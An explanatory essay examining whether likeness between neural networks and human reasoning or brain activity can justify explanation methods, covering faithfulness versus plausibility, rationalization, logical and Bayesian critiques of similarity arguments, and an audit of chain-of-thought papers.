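# Can comparisons with human reasoning and the brain justify explanations of neural networks?

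## Neural networks, their explanations, and the comparison with people

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple numerical units, with connection strengths learned from data. Such networks recognise images and translate and write text. Even the people who build them usually cannot tell why a network gave a particular output. An explanation method is any procedure that produces an account, meant for people, of why the network gave that output. Researchers often defend these accounts by comparing networks with people. They argue that networks reason as people do, that networks work as the brain does, or that explanations of networks need be no better than those people give of themselves. Whether networks resemble people is a separate question from whether a given explanation accurately describes a given network.

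*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system that writes sentences to explain how a neural network labels images. In one example, the network labels a photograph of a waterbird "western grebe", and the explanation is that the bird has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye", which is a reason a birdwatcher might well give too.

The sentence is true of the bird if the bird in the photograph has a red eye, and true of the species if red eyes help to tell western grebes from other birds. Even then, it is true of the network only if something in the network's computation responded to the red eye and so raised the score for "western grebe". If so, painting the eye brown in the photograph should lower the score.

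The design of Hendricks and colleagues' bird-identification system does not ensure that its explanations match what the classifier computed. The classifier is a network that labels each photograph as one of 200 species and is right 84% of the time. A second network writes the explanation, using the label and 8,192 numbers from a late layer of the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues trained this second network on descriptions of bird photographs that other people had collected for another purpose, and none of the descriptions explained why a bird belonged to its species. Training rewarded the second network for matching these descriptions and for writing sentences from which another program could guess the species, but not for matching what the classifier had computed.

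The team also gave the sentence generator photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole with the false label "painted bunting". The resulting sentences named colours that were not in the photographs. The photograph still had some influence on the oriole's sentence, which named red and yellow, close to the bird's real yellow-orange.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose to write justifications because they thought people without technical training would find them more useful. A later paper, *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017), called the results "post-hoc rationalizations". The term "post hoc" usually describes an explanation produced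 after the output by something other than the computation that produced the output.

There is a similar recent case outside the laboratory. iNaturalist, a platform where millions of people record wild plants and animals, uses a vision model to suggest species. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* recounts that the platform announced in June 2025 that it wanted to offer "a why as well". That December, it released a separate demonstration with identification tips for about 150 species, which a language model had condensed from remarks by 32 experienced users and staff (iNaturalist, 2025). The tips may be excellent guides to the species, but they cannot explain the vision model's suggestions because none of their content comes from that model.

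### What a network computes

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, holds 150,528 of them. A unit in the first layer takes some of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight (its connection strength), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

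Often *f* just replaces negative sums with zero. The results feed into the next layer, and so on up to the last layer, which produces one score per species. The species with the highest score becomes the label. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's scores with the correct labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, without anyone assigning any weight to detect red eyes.

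In one sense, the arithmetic that produces the label "western grebe" is always a complete explanation of it, but that arithmetic does not divide into anything like reasons. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) observe in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that only the full model with its weights describes the whole mechanism, and that post hoc methods reduce it substantially.

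Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has worked on neural networks for about fifty years, gave two reasons why a network's answers can be hard to explain in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). First, an answer may depend on a huge number of weak regularities in the data. If 600,000 favour yes and 300,000 of equal strength favour no, the answer is plainly yes, but the only way to explain it is to go through the 600,000. Second, inspecting single units helps little, because the effect of a unit deep in the network depends on what the other units are doing, and that changes with every input. Hinton called his example extreme. For some photographs, a network may depend on only a handful of features, and a short explanation could then be nearly right. Only tests on the particular network can show which is the case.

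### Kinds of explanation

Many methods highlight parts of the input, such as a saliency map that colours the pixels of the bird photograph by their importance for the label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual ways of scoring importance in text. One is to delete or mask a part and measure how the output changes. Another is to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if that part changed slightly. Both have close equivalents for images. Some researchers also treat attention weights as importance scores. Many networks compute these numbers to set how strongly they draw on each part of the input. A bright patch on the grebe's head shows where something mattered, but not what it was. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), pathologists who see such maps tend to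 fill this gap with their own assumptions and credit the system with human-like reasoning.

Other methods approximate the network with a simpler model. LIME alters an input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a small model that imitates the network near that input. SHAP divides the output among the parts of the input. Each part's share is the average difference it makes when added to various combinations of the other parts. Both methods usually produce importance scores, so their results can look just like a saliency map.

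An explanation can also consist of examples. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a network that compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs and displays the matches. Other explanations consist of named concepts, such as "red eye" or "pointed bill", from which a person can work out the decision. Experts need to label such concepts, as Hendricks and colleagues noted, and the list may need revising for each new species.

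The last kind of explanation is free text, such as the grebe sentence. Language models, which are networks trained to produce text, can justify an answer after giving it, or they can first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) combined written reasons with highlighting. Its system produced one map of the image regions used for the answer and another of those used for the justification, so that a reader could check whether the two maps matched.

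### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computed. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard source for this distinction, and researchers still relied on it in late 2026.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose covering the grebe's eye leaves the score unchanged, but painting out the water makes it drop sharply. The sentence about the red eye is then plausible but unfaithful. "The score rose because of ripples along the lower edge" would be faithful, but a birdwatcher would consider ripples a bad reason for identifying a grebe. That explanation would still be useful to an engineer, because it predicts that the network will make mistakes when a grebe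 is on land.

Readers cannot tell these cases apart by reading. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Their argument applies to one of the results for the bird sentences, in which two experienced birdwatchers looked at 91 photographs and ranked the sentences of five systems by how well they explained the species. The full system had the best mean rank, 2.78, compared with 3.11 for a system that only described the picture. This result is evidence that the sentences are plausible, and a fair test of the justifications Hendricks and colleagues set out to write, but it is not evidence of what the classifier computed.

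A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. In other settings, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. For example, a judge might mistake it for the model's actual grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

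Language models tend to be pushed towards giving plausible explanations of themselves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to how developers train the models, and adds that most evaluations of these explanations also measure plausibility.

An explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so it cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs but not others. Judging how faithful an explanation is still requires a test it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this condition explicitly and points to methods that explain nothing about the network, because their output stays the same when its weights are randomised.

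### Three arguments from the comparison with people

Tests of this kind are laborious, and the comparison with people can seem to make them unnecessary. It supports three different arguments. The likeness argument is the most direct:

1. People reach a judgement such as "this is a western grebe" through reasons of a familiar kind, for instance by comparing telling parts of the bird with examples they know.
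2. The network reaches its judgement in the same way.
3. Therefore an explanation made up of such reasons describes the network.

Chen and colleagues write that their network "reasons in a similar way" to people who point out typical parts of an image. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, call the decisions of their bird classifier "similar to human reasoning: Does the bird have a red throat?" Both teams built the steps they display into the computation, so neither relies on the comparison alone. But Chen and colleagues model their network on how people "describe their own thinking", which may differ from how people think, so the claim that the network reasons like people needs separate support.

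The brain argument is the version of the likeness argument that looks inside the skull:

1. Human reasoning is the work of the brain.
2. The network's internal activity resembles the brain's.
3. Systems whose internal activity is similar work in similar ways.
4. Therefore the network reasons as people do, and explanations in human terms fit it.

The evidence for the second premise is usually a brain alignment score, which measures how well a network's internal activity predicts or matches recorded brain activity.

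The parity argument has a different aim:

1. People's explanations of their own decisions are often incomplete and sometimes invented.
2. We accept those explanations and go on trusting the people who give them.
3. Machines should not have to meet a stricter standard than people.
4. Therefore a network need not explain itself better than a person does.

People sometimes confabulate, which means they invent a sincere but false explanation of why they did something. Afroogh and colleagues cite people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the real cause was which hand they favour. They also note that people trust one another even though human brains are opaque. But they reject the conclusion that unfaithful explanations are good enough, and want experts to verify a system's outputs instead.

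The parity argument does not need networks to resemble brains or reason like people, so it would apply equally to a machine that worked like nothing in nature. Low brain alignment scores would not weaken it. They would not refute the likeness argument either, if behaviour gave independent grounds for thinking that a network reasons as people do. Showing that machines should meet a higher standard than people would not establish whether networks resemble people.

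The arguments are also hard to combine. The likeness and brain arguments are meant to show that a human-style explanation is faithful, whereas the parity argument is meant to excuse one that is not. The more often people invent their reasons, the weaker the first premise of the likeness argument becomes. A network that worked as people do might therefore produce false accounts of itself too.

### Where the comparison came from

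The comparison with the brain predates any working neural network. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) started from the idea that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a proposition that is true or false. They showed that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, there is a net of such cells that behaves as the expression describes.

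The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he described the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, as a "hypothetical nervous system" and a theory of how organisms sense, store and use information. After newspapers greeted it with headlines such as "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", Rosenblatt insisted in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", not an invention for recognising patterns. He traced its units to McCulloch and Pitts, wrote "neurons" in quotation marks, and admitted that he had simplified the biology.

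Neural networks are thus called "neural" because their first designers wanted to understand the brain, and the name is not evidence that a modern image classifier works like one. Rosenblatt also reasoned in the opposite direction from the brain argument. He hoped to learn about the brain, whose workings were obscure, by analysing a network whose properties he knew. In the brain argument, human reasoning is treated as the familiar system and used to interpret the network.

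## How researchers appeal to human reasoning when they defend explanations

Researchers who defend explanations by comparing networks with people differ a good deal in what they conclude from the comparison.

### Claims that a network reasons as people do

In *P2ExNet*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2020) built a network that classifies time series, which are measurements taken one after another, such as the positions of a pen during writing. They describe the result as "an inference process similar to the human reasoning".

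The network compresses a series into a shorter list of numbers. It then compares segments of this list with prototypes, which are typical patterns it learned for each class during training. The closer the match, the more a prototype adds to its class's score, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The explanation shows the matching prototypes and where in the series they matched. Mercier and colleagues took the idea of matching parts from Chen and colleagues' bird classifier.

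Mercier and colleagues cite earlier writing on natural thinking and on analogy, and argue that people, like the network, compare new things with concepts they already have. In one experiment, they replaced part of each series with a prototype and checked whether the network changed its answer. On a set of handwritten digits, the replacement covered about 69% of the data. A prototype for the predicted class left the answer unchanged in 99.3% of cases, and a prototype for another class in only 8.8%. This is good evidence that the prototypes stand for patterns the network uses to tell the classes apart. No people took part in the experiments, so the results cannot show that people recognise digits this way. The explanation doesn't depend on that similarity, because the prototypes are part of the network's computation and the replacement test would mean the same if human recognition worked quite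 differently.

Geoffrey Hinton claimed more broadly in 2025 that language models understand sentences much as people do. A defender of human-style explanations would still have to show that this shared understanding yields reasons that someone can state. Hinton's own example from 2024 makes that doubtful. If an answer depends on hundreds of thousands of weak regularities, a network could understand a sentence as a person does, and its answer could still have no short explanation.

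### Similar activity in brains and networks

In *On the cognitive alignment between humans and machines*, Rothermel, Daftarian and colleagues (2024) compared an image-generating network with brain scans of four people who had looked at more than 9,000 pictures. They found that a linear formula related the network's internal numbers to the brain activity at least as well as the more complicated formulas they tried. They also altered the features linked to a picture's emotional tone, both in the network and in the brain data, and found consistent effects. They concluded that the results "suggest a universal cognitive alignment", which is a broad claim to base on four people and one model.

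The study supports one premise of the brain argument, that network activity resembles brain activity. Rothermel and colleagues expect it to help research on basic cognition and mental disorders. Anyone using the study to defend an explanation would need two more premises, that similar activity means similar reasoning and that the explanation describes that reasoning correctly.

*XAI2Brain* (2026), a more cautious paper, proposes a framework that uses explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops explanation methods, to link research on neural networks with research on the brain. It states that artificial neural representations "are not equivalent to biological neural representations". The similarities it accepts are "functional and informational", meaning that a network and a brain may do similar jobs or carry similar information without being built alike.

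*XAI2Brain* recommends some explanation methods partly because they resemble human thought. It favors explanations that use prototypes and compare whole objects, rather than listing separate features or pixels, because they "more closely resemble how humans naturally organize and interpret information". It also likens explanations of the form "the output would have been different if..." to human hypothetical thinking. These resemblances are between the explanation and the way its reader thinks, so they are a reason to expect the explanation to be easy to follow, but not to think it faithful to the network. An explanation made of examples may suit people very well even when the network used no examples. The paper concedes that evidence from different fields and groups of users is still limited.

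### People's explanations as a precedent

In 2018 Ehsan and colleagues proposed "AI rationalization". In a passage quoted by Páez (2019) in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, they say that people sometimes lack conscious access to their reasons and then "create plausible explanations on the spot when pressed". They add that others accept these rationalizations as giving "some lay insight into the mind of the other". These two claims match the first two premises of the parity argument almost word for word.

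Páez objects that such explanations may sound plausible but are not factive. A factive explanation is one in which both the explanation and the thing it explains are true. He does not demand complete truth, though, because he thinks that explanations in this strict sense are out of reach for opaque networks and that simplified models can give people understanding without them. He compares these models to a subway map, which distorts distances but must show the right number of lines and stations to be useful. A simplified model of a network should likewise be as faithful as possible, and it should be clear where it fails. A rationalization need not get even the basic facts about the network right. Páez therefore also lowers the standard, but his precedent is scientific models, which researchers can check against the things they represent.

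Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that we should expect less from explanations as models grow, because people can take in only so much information and an explanation of a larger model must leave more out. Sarkar supposes that models will eventually become as complex as human behaviour, and uses how people explain themselves to predict how well anyone will be able to explain these "brain-scale" models. People cannot observe their own neurons, overlook many influences on their behaviour, and shape their explanations to get a particular result. Sarkar concludes that users may not be able to expect a satisfactory explanation for every prediction of a brain-scale model.

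Sarkar also thinks that everyday explanations often work well. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled and I had to walk" has explained being late without describing any brain activity. Such answers work because both people understand what the questioner wants to know. Sarkar adds that most uses of technology have low stakes, and that many need no explanation.

Sarkar's argument is weakest where it moves from people to models. He explicitly leaves aside "the differences between software and wetware" (the brain), although the forecast depends on how much those differences matter. He does discuss one difference, which is that engineers can in theory reproduce any output of a model and inspect every number behind it. He expects this to help little because the numbers are at the wrong level of detail, much as physicists can describe a flowing liquid without following its particles. That is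 a fair objection to giving users a list of numbers. But engineers can also test an explanation in a way nobody can with a colleague's brain, by changing one thing in the model, running it again and checking whether the explanation predicted the result.

### An audit of 1,000 papers

Quotations show that researchers make these appeals, but not how often. The closest thing to a count is in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how many papers depend on a chain of thought being a true account of what the language model computed.

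They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the public archive arXiv that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. The papers date from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. A program extracted up to 12,000 characters from each paper, taken from the abstract, the start of the introduction, the conclusion, the limitations and the passages around interpretability terms. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then assigned each paper to one of five levels. Its instructions included a test question: which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation?

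| Level | Use of the chain of thought | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No claim about interpretability | 63.1% together with level 1 |
| 1 | Interpretability mentioned only as framing | (see level 0) |
| 2 | Text shown to people as an explanation, with no main result depending on it | 15.2% |
| 3 | Text treated as an account of the computation within the method, for example to diagnose errors | 18.6% |
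| 4 | Text relied on for safety, such as human oversight or a decision to deploy | 3.1% |

Papers at levels 3 and 4 make up 21.7% of the total, and their monthly share did not fall over the period. The rate was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37, or 38%). In law and finance it was close to the overall rate (3 of 13, or 23%), but 13 papers are too few to say much about the field.

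The medical cases show how researchers can rely on a comparison with people without stating it. Barez and colleagues describe systems that might, for instance, estimate the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and write out reasoning steps for the estimate. The developers of such systems called them more interpretable because the steps drew on clinical guidelines and medical knowledge. A doctor would recognise these steps, which makes the text plausible but doesn't show that the model followed them.

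Barez and colleagues also collected 276 papers whose central goal was interpretability. Most of them, 165, did not use chain of thought at all, but 81 used it as a component of their proposed method and 20 used it as the means of interpretation.

The figure of 21.7% depends heavily on GPT-4o's classifications. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two sets of labels differed by at most one level for 80% of the papers. But GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the human reader placed lower. Most of these papers used chains of thought inside a method, for example as a training signal, without claiming that the text made the model interpretable. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers in the top two levels, the same rate as in the full set, the human reader disagreed with nearly half of those labels. The true share could then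 be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged in those levels.

The sample also ends in June 2025, so it cannot show whether researchers have since become more careful, for instance in response to newer evidence on whether chains of thought are faithful. The audit's five levels measure trust in a kind of explanation, but they don't record whether a paper compares the model with people, so we can't use the audit to count how many papers defend that trust with such a comparison. A researcher may trust a chain of thought because the model writes it before the answer and may use it to reach that answer, which requires no likeness to human reasoning. A paper at level 1 might also claim in passing that its model thinks like a person.

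Barez and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models think like humans. They mention human confabulation mainly as a warning, and they reject the argument that it excuses unfaithful explanations from machines.

### Does the field assume that networks reason like people?

Afroogh and colleagues make a much broader charge, listing five false assumptions of explainable AI. The second is that "there is a cognitive and methodological alignment between AI and human reasoning". They object that scientists form hypotheses, run experiments and look for causes, whereas current AI detects statistical patterns in large amounts of data.

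Afroogh and colleagues claim that researchers who develop explanation methods take alignment between people and neural networks for granted, and that this belief is false. To support the first claim, they cite only the brain-scan study by Rothermel and colleagues. That study tested for alignment between people and one image-generating network and reported it as a finding, so it cannot show that researchers who develop explanation methods assume it.

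Their other evidence mostly concerns the second claim. *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (2025) describes how people and machines differ in applying what they have learned to new cases, and notes that people commonly do so by abstraction and by learning concepts. These differences are evidence against the view that machines reason like people, but they don't show that the field holds that view. Afroogh and colleagues also point to explanation methods that fail tests, such as some that produce similar pictures after researchers randomise the network's weights. These failures show that the methods are unfaithful, whether or not the network reasons like a person.

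The better evidence from Afroogh and colleagues is about the language researchers use. Researchers often read attention weights as showing what a model is "focusing on", which applies a term from human psychology to a set of numbers. Afroogh and colleagues also cite two works to support the claim that explainable AI often describes systems in human terms, though they add that this varies between methods. Such descriptions may encourage the belief that a network reasons like a person, but a researcher can use them without holding that belief.

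Some of the methods that Afroogh and colleagues criticise do not need the assumption. LIME uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, however unlike a person. It uses a simple model to help the reader understand the explanation. The clearest claims of likeness, such as those of Mercier and colleagues, come from researchers who build the explanation into the network. The critique by Afroogh and colleagues excludes such networks because it covers only post hoc explanations.

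Other researchers treat likeness to human reasoning as a goal not yet reached. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that high-stakes decisions often call for AI systems that "reason similarly to their users", and sets out what existing methods lack. This paper and the denial of equivalence in *XAI2Brain* show that the assumption is not universal, although two papers cannot show how common it is. The charge made by Afroogh and colleagues is fair to some papers, but they have not shown that it is true of the field.

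Afroogh and colleagues also rely on a comparison with people when they propose that experts certify AI systems, much as society certifies professionals whose minds are "cognitive black-boxes". Such certification does not require a network to reason like a person. But an examination can test only a sample of cases, and examiners trust a doctor who passes partly because they know how people who can handle those cases tend to handle others. If machines generalise differently from people, as Afroogh and colleagues maintain, examiners can infer less from a machine's pass. Their proposal that experts keep checking a system's outputs would reduce this risk but give the experts more work.

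## Why similarity does not by itself show a shared way of working

The likeness and brain arguments both infer how a network works from an observable similarity. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) rewrote that inference in formal logic to see whether it holds. Their examples come from cognitive computational neuroscience, which uses networks as models of the brain to learn about people, but using people to explain a network relies on the same inference.

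### A rule that researchers apply in one direction

Guest and Martin took phrases from published papers and distilled them into a rule, which researchers use like this:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with them.
3. Therefore this model does what humans do.

Logicians call this form modus ponens. It is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. But anyone who accepts the first premise must also accept that if a model does not do what humans do, it does not correlate with human data. Applying the rule backwards in this way is called modus tollens.

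Guest and Martin point out that when a network makes errors a person would not, researchers almost never conclude that it is unlike a person. For example, some networks label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers usually conclude from such failures that the network needs different training or a different design, and some look for something human-like in the error.

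The backwards argument would lead to a false conclusion, because researchers have found the correlation on ordinary photographs. The failures instead refute the rule, since a network can match people on one set of pictures without doing what people do.

Guest and Martin doubt that anyone explicitly believes that a model that correlates with human data must do what humans do. Researchers can defend the converse, that a model that does what humans do will correlate with human data. But inferring a shared way of working from the correlation is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

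The rule is a reconstruction, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that some papers hedge the inference with "may". They did not count how many researchers draw it. Their quotations show that the field's wording makes the fallacy easy to commit, but they don't establish that researchers generally make it.

Treating successes and failures differently also has a respectable defence. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) point out in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the training images or the measurements. When a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic does not tell us which. When astronomers saw planets stray from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, they looked for an unseen planet before they doubted the laws. Doerig and colleagues likewise treat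 the failures of networks as "signposts" to better models, and judge the whole research programme by whether it keeps producing new insights and successful predictions.

This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it does little to help someone defend an explanation. Doerig and colleagues explicitly decline to treat any current network as the true model of the brain. The claim that a bird classifier reasons like a birdwatcher is about one network in its present form, and the prospect that a later network will be more human-like does not support it.

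### Two clocks with the same face

Affirming the consequent fails here because different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and both keep time, although one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Someone who knew only clockwork might explain the microchip clock in terms of a spring and gears, and advise its owner to wind it. That explanation would be false even though it fit everything anyone could observe on the dial.

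Two systems can also have similar internal activity but work differently. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated circuits of nerve cells that produce the same firing pattern, although their ion channels and synapses (the connections between cells) have entirely different properties. Recordings from living animals confirmed that individuals with different circuits can produce the same rhythm.

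Artificial networks can also perform the same task in different ways. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, networks trained on the same task with the same measure of error switched between rhythms by different internal mechanisms, depending on their starting weights. One part of the structure was much the same in most training runs, so the task evidently constrained the solution without fully determining it.

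### How much a similarity is worth

Scientists can reply that they seldom deduce anything. They weigh evidence, which can support a conclusion without proving it. A doctor who sees a typical measles rash and suspects measles also reasons from effect to cause. *Affirming the explanandum* (Trpin, 2024) uses probability theory to work out when such inferences are justified.

The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which states how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network shares the human mechanism for some task, and the evidence is that it passes a test of similarity to people. Then:

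*P*(shared | pass) = *P*(pass | shared) × *P*(shared) / [*P*(pass | shared) × *P*(shared) + *P*(pass | unshared) × *P*(unshared)]

Here *P*(shared) is the probability of a shared mechanism before the test, and *P*(pass | unshared) is the probability that a network with some other mechanism would pass. If *P*(shared) is 0.20, and 90% of networks with a shared mechanism pass but so do 60% of the others, then a pass raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27. The network still probably works differently from a person. If only 10% of the others pass, the probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

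| Unshared mechanisms that pass | Probability of a shared mechanism after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but they show that the value of a similarity depends on how easily other mechanisms produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The test in the last row of the table undermines none. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives an everyday example. If trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes every day of the week, seeing them do so today does not suggest that it is Monday.

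On an easy test, like the one in the middle row, a failure should change our minds more than a pass, because nearly every network with the human mechanism would have passed. Researchers who emphasize passes and excuse failures are therefore giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

They may answer, in the spirit of Doerig and colleagues, that a network with the right mechanism can fail for lack of suitable training. That may be so, but then a pass is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. If only 70% of networks that share the mechanism pass the easy test, a failure lowers the probability of a shared mechanism to 0.16 instead of 0.06, but a pass raises it only to 0.23.

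Guest and Martin anticipated the appeal to probability. They argue that it cannot make up for premises that do not fit the world, and that inferring the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from. Bayes' rule does answer the objection that the reasoning is invalid. But the problem of the two clocks remains, because the result still depends on how likely a system is to pass the test without sharing the mechanism.

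To a fly, a moving pattern seems to reverse direction when its light and dark parts swap at every step. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested for this illusion in 50 trained versions of a network whose connections follow a wiring map of the fruit fly's visual system. In one condition, 37 of the 50 showed the reversal. All ten of the small and medium-sized ordinary image networks that Dhawan trained on the same task showed it too, so the illusion is poor evidence that a network shares the fly's mechanism.

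Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often the best match is the wrong one. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. They then had each network in turn generate artificial judgements, refitted all 20 networks to these, and checked whether the network that had generated the judgements predicted them best. It did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. Guessing would have succeeded 5% of the time, so a best fit is evidence that a network produced the judgements. But the network that produced them was always among the 20 candidates, and with human judgements nobody can be sure that any candidate works the way people do.

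The most ambitious argument for a shared way of working is that other mechanisms would rarely pass a demanding test. Harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both master a hard task should resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalized this idea in *Contravariance Theory*. One of their theorems concerns two minimal networks, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer duplicates the work of others. If a linear formula converts the activity in one network's last layer into that of the other, then their individual units also match in the earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that networks and brains will probably inevitably converge when both are minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

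If the theorem applied to brains, a network that works differently from the brain would be much less likely to pass a hard test. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it does. They name two assumptions that need checking: that brains and networks are both minimal, and that learning does not steer them towards the rare exceptions. The first assumption is doubtful for many networks in use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that removed parts of networks and suggest that only a fraction of the units and connections is critical to performance.

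### Known differences between networks and brains

The prior probability of 0.20 also needs a justification, and the physical differences between networks and brains are one reason to keep it low. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, who favour using networks as brain models, describe several:

- **Learning.** Most networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight should change. Neuroscientists have traditionally considered this biologically implausible. A network's weights also usually stay fixed after training, whereas brains go on learning as they perceive.
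- **Signals.** A unit passes on a single number, which loosely corresponds to a nerve cell's rate of firing. Real nerve cells send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and have a more complex structure and behaviour over time.
- **Feedback.** Many image networks send signals only forwards, from the photograph to the label. Brains also send signals back from later areas to earlier ones.
- **Training data.** Image classifiers have typically needed huge numbers of labelled pictures. Animals learn from far fewer examples, often without labels and sometimes from a single case.

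Researchers have tried to narrow each of these gaps. Some networks include feedback connections, and Storrs and Kriegeskorte report that these can substantially improve recognition under difficult conditions. Language models need few labels because they learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text, but they process far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Most progress toward a version of backpropagation that a brain could use has been theoretical. Standard backpropagation sends error signals back using the same connection strengths that carried the signals forward, and biologists know of no way for synapses to do this. Storrs and Kriegeskorte cite several proposals for avoiding this problem. In one, published by Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues in 2016, the errors return through separate connections with fixed random strengths, and the forward connections gradually adjust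 until these signals become useful for learning. Such work shows that a brain might learn in a similar way, but experiments on brains are needed to find out whether it does.

None of these differences proves that networks and people reason differently, because multiple realizability also weakens the critics' argument. Two people can multiply 25 by 12 differently, one by long multiplication and the other by tripling four 25s. A schoolchild and a computer program can both use long multiplication, although one has nerve cells and the other has transistors. A claim that two systems are alike therefore has to specify the level of description. Spikes matter much more to the claim that a network works like a brain at the level of individual cells than to the claim that it identifies birds by comparing parts with stored examples.

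For the same reason, copying the brain's structure does not guarantee a shared mechanism. All 50 networks that Dhawan studied have the fly's wiring, but they do not all depend on it in the same way. Dhawan silenced two groups of motion-detecting cells and tested whether each network could still produce a particular response to moving images. The response survived in at most two of eight test clips in 40 of the networks, and in three or more clips in the other ten.

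### Ability and mechanism

Networks can now do things that many people thought required human reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If reasoning means reaching new conclusions by valid steps, critics who said that networks cannot reason were wrong.

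Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that many disputes about whether machines "understand" arise because people use different criteria. Behaviourists look for successful performance, while functionalists ask whether the right processes take place inside. The word "reason" is ambiguous in the same way. A critic who accepts the model's proof but insists that the model was not really reasoning has switched from the behaviourist criterion to the functionalist one, and now needs to explain what happened inside the model. An admirer who concludes that the model must have thought like a mathematician needs to explain this too.

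The Lean check cannot settle that dispute, because it establishes only that each step follows from earlier ones. The result would be the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a network or a program that tried combinations at random. The written proof also doesn't record how its author found it, which is true of human proofs too. In 2019, when networks could do much less, Storrs and Kriegeskorte made the general point that performing well at a task that people perform well is not strong evidence of similar computation.

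When a model outperforms people, that is, if anything, a difference from them. Guest and Martin note that researchers readily use models with superhuman memory and do not treat that memory as making the models less like people. No mathematician had proved the local smoothing conjecture in 35 years, so we cannot compare how the model reached its proof with how a person did.

### From a likeness to an explanation

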